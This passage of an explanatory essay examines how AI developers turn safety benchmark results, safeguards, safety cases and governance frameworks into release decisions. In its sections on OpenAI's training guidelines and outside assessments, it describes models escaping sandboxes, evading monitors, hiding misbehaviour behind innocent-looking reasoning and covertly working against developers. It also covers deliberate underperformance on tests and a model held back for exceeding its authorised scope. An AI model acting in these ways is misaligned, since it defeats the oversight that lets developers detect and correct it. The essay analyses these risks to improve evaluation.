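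One proposed formula comes closer to the likelihood of a failure by multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of real queries. Adding these products across all categories gives the overall failure rate in use.

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, using refusal rates from a public benchmark and query shares from WildChat. The paper's printed results for violence and sexual content don't follow from its formula, so the last column here gives all four results recalculated from the paper's inputs.

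| Category | Failures on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

On the benchmark, the model fails most often on violence prompts, but the formula gives almost six times as many failures on real queries for sexual content. These figures are rough at best, because the formula assumes that the model fails as often on real queries as on benchmark prompts in the same category, and many real queries are probably milder. It also counts every answer other than a refusal as a failure.

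Severity can reverse the order again. By these figures, self-harm would contribute more to expected harm than sexual content if one failure on self-harm did more than about 820 times as much damage as one on sexual content. Many people would put the ratio higher, since a bad answer about self-harm can contribute to a death. The people deciding on release still have to judge whether the ratio is above or below 820.

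Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as an industry standard. A scale from 1 to 5 is also hard to use in a calculation like this one, because a 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2.

Multiplying severity by likelihood works only for harms that somebody has listed. To see what the benchmarks leave out, Yu and colleagues sorted them by how well people already understand the risks they test:

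- 170 test known risks with predetermined prompts or triggers.
- 33 search for new forms of a risk that people already anticipate, for example by generating new jailbreaks.
- 5 cover problems that researchers have documented elsewhere but seldom bring into safety testing, such as a model's poorer performance on unfamiliar data.
- 2 look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

Only 72 benchmarks state which risks they don't cover. The reviewers used their own judgement to sort the benchmarks. The sample consists of published benchmarks, so developers' private suites may be more balanced. OpenAI's deployment simulation, for instance, includes an open-ended search for new misbehaviour. Still, a developer that relied on public benchmarks would learn hardly anything about new dangers, though it would learn a lot about familiar ones.

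### Results with and without safeguards

A release decision also depends on what would happen if the safeguards failed. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, argues that companies should publish both what a model can do before any safety measures and how it responds to dangerous requests once they are in place. By its count, most companies reported only one or the other when the research organisation FAR.AI published it in July 2025.

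The researchers' example uses four models that are now old. They couldn't get versions without safety measures, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge from its answers to chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
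|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

Claude, Gemini and o1 had similar compliance rates, but o1 knew more, so its safety depended more heavily on its refusals. Bowen and colleagues conclude that o1 might be suitable for controlled access as long as OpenAI kept its weights (the numbers that make up the model) secure, while Claude and Gemini might be safe even with broader access. GPT-4o combined high knowledge with high compliance, which made it the most worrying of the four.

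They set the thresholds at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, and acknowledge that both are arbitrary. Answering multiple-choice chemistry questions is also very different from making a weapon. But the case for two results doesn't depend on these numbers. If a model is safe only because it knows little, a more capable successor may not be. If it is safe only because of a filter, a single bypass exposes everything the model knows.

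Publishing detailed results on dangerous capabilities might help attackers choose a model. Bowen and colleagues would therefore accept less disclosure, as long as companies state whether a model exceeds a threshold set in advance. They also want government institutes to test versions without safeguards. Practice has since moved somewhat toward these proposals. For example, OpenAI reported two sets of biology results for GPT-5.5 Instant.

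### How a safety case joins the evidence

Safety-critical industries already have a format for arguments with many premises, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer of a safety case starts with the overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. A pass rate might support one of the smaller claims.

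A release decision depends as much on how a system will be deployed as on the system itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, and notes that deployment comes in many types and degrees. An argument for offering a model through a company's own servers may rest on filters and account bans. That argument would not justify publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could run the model without those safeguards.

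On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safer training that call safety cases "an aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and exclude deployment inside or outside the company. They are therefore not a safety case for a release, but they do show how one could combine different kinds of evidence. They have three parts:

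- Alignment training should make the model less inclined to misbehave. OpenAI recommends cleaning the training data, penalising models that exploit their test environments, and tracking whether models recognise tests, with limits that block further progress.
- Containment should hold a model that misbehaves anyway. OpenAI recommends having snapshots of its most advanced models attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which training takes place, to find gaps.
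- Monitoring should catch whatever gets through. The recommendations include live monitors, records that nobody can alter, and an alarm that calls a member of staff and automatically pauses the run.

Suppose a model attempts to escape in 1 of every 1,000 runs, the sandbox fails against 1 attempt in 100, and the monitors miss 1 escape in 10. If these chances are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in one run in a million. But a model able to escape the sandbox may also be good at avoiding monitors. If the monitors miss half of the escapes, the rate is 1 in 200,000, five times as high. A safety case therefore needs evidence about how the layers perform together as well as separately.

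The developer also has to keep one kind of evidence from making another less reliable. OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they do, training could teach the model to write reasoning that looks innocent, which would make monitors that read the reasoning much less useful.

A planned outside assessment of OpenAI shows the same dependence between claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that the research organisation Apollo will examine four claims about whether models might secretly work against their developers: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims about tests and internal use both rest on seeing no misbehaviour, which is weak evidence unless somebody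 would have seen it, so both depend heavily on the claim about detection. OpenAI describes its first round of outside assessments, including Apollo's, as complementing its safety cases.

A safety case can be wrong, and the developer writing it has a reason to find its own argument persuasive. METR's verdict on Anthropic's case about automated research shows that a long, careful document can fail to support its conclusion. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before. The main benefit of a safety case may simply be that the developer writes down its premises, so a critic can point to the one that fails.

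### Who decides, and by what rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High and Critical thresholds for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A board committee oversees the leadership's decisions on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

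The thresholds are descriptions in words. For example, a model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Test scores are evidence of whether a model has reached this point, but somebody has to interpret them. Under the framework, OpenAI should also allow for the possibility that a model is deliberately underperforming, either by finding a way to bring out its real ability or by assuming a cautious upper estimate.

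OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it doesn't determine what should happen when a score for hate or gore falls. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document explaining how its practices meet new laws in California and the EU, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to the public. The reviews also cover the model's safeguards.

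At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision about Claude Opus 4.6. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of the three companies' policies that year, adds that Anthropic would escalate high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. When a model reached an alert threshold in Google DeepMind's tests, one or more internal councils had to review and approve a response plan.

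At all three companies, a high score on a test of dangerous capability leads to stronger safeguards, and people inside the company judge whether those are enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the policies it compared also set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards prove insufficient. Whether a halt happens when it should depends on how well people judge the safeguards.

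Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that companies mostly don't explain this judgement. OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, but placed it just below the High threshold without saying what result would have led it to rate the model High. Google DeepMind ruled out dangerous biological capabilities for Gemini 2.5 Pro and published results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

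He also argued that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then about 0.72 after it allowed the model several attempts. On part of another research test, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for a model that had scored 0.51 in METR's testing, but cautioned that the figures weren't directly comparable.

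One reader replied that the tests require little long-term memory and no learning on the job, so a model can match experts on them and still be of limited use to a weapons maker. High thresholds would then be reasonable. This is a plausible defence of the companies' conclusions, but the companies should still have included their reasoning in the reports. The same reader agreed that Anthropic's lack of transparency was a problem.

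Some of the criticism is out of date. OpenAI erred on the side of caution with GPT-5.5 Instant, treating it as highly capable in biology even though it scored below the experts on two tests. But the central criticism, that readers can't see how the conclusion follows from the scores, is much the same as the one METR made about Anthropic in May 2026.

### Why a failure can settle more than a pass

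One serious failure can justify delaying a release, because the argument for release depends on every premise holding. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In a November post, OpenAI said it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. High scores on hate speech or medical advice couldn't have shown that the model would stay within its authorised scope.

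A small calculation shows why the two results differ in weight. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious flaw. Its test catches such a flaw 60% of the time and raises a false alarm for 2% of sound models. If the model fails, the chance of a flaw rises to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 88%.

If it passes, the chance falls only to

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 9%.

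A failure makes a flaw nearly certain, while a pass cuts the chance of one by about half. Both results assume that sound models rarely fail. If 30% of them did, a failure would raise the chance of a flaw to only 33%. The developer should therefore read the transcripts before acting on a bad score, as OpenAI did when its grader wrongly failed some of the Claude models' answers.

Some genuine failures don't justify a delay. The harm may be minor, or another safeguard may reliably stop it. Waiting also keeps the old model in service, and that model may be worse. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5's fast model in October 2025, a month's delay would have left users with a version that scored far lower on mental health evaluations. A developer should ask whether the new model's failure is worse than the old model's behavior, unless the new model has abilities that make a new kind of harm possible.

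Holding a model back also creates pressure to retrain it until it passes, so the final check should use new scenarios.

### A critic from inside

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its major launches. On 3 October 2026, he announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, in The Indian Express, reports that he worked at the company for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the reports for 12 launches.

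Robinson mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems emerge. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as writing that as OpenAI sprints between launches, "it is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him comparing AI companies with nuclear engineering and aviation, which he says have far more redundancy and rigour. He wants AI companies to draw on the safety expertise of such fields. He also wants new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems.

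OpenAI responded that it was working more with external evaluators and improving its live monitoring. A spokesperson said the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged an internal culture "that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI and California both have a stake in the matter, and the lawsuit's claims are so far only allegations.

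Robinson knew better than almost anyone how OpenAI turned test results into published reports. The criticisms quoted in these accounts concern pace and culture, and don't include a claim that the published scores were false. This fits the rest of the evidence, since a company can report every number accurately and still release too soon. Informed people at OpenAI evidently disagreed about how much care is enough.

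The disagreement is largely about whether mistakes can be noticed and undone. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, and its limited trial of a long-running model exposed faults that the tests had missed. Trial and error worked reasonably well in those cases, though some users may have been harmed in the meantime. It is a poor method for a model that helps someone release a pathogen or escapes human control, because the first error may be irreversible. A pass rate that is enough to justify one release could therefore be nowhere near enough for another.

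### What to state beside a pass rate

For each pass rate, a report should state:

- the harm that the test is meant to measure, what counts as a failure, and which related risks it leaves out
- the number of distinct prompts, where they came from, and the number of failures, with a confidence interval
- who or what graded the answers, and how often experts disagreed with the grader on this model
- how severe the failures were, with an estimate of how often they would occur in real use
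- the previous model's score on the same test with the same grader
- whether the developer used the test, or anything like it, to train the model or choose between versions
- the reasoning setting and the safeguards that were active, with results both with and without those safeguards
- any signs that the model recognised the test
- the result that would have delayed the release, when the developer set that limit, and who made the final decision
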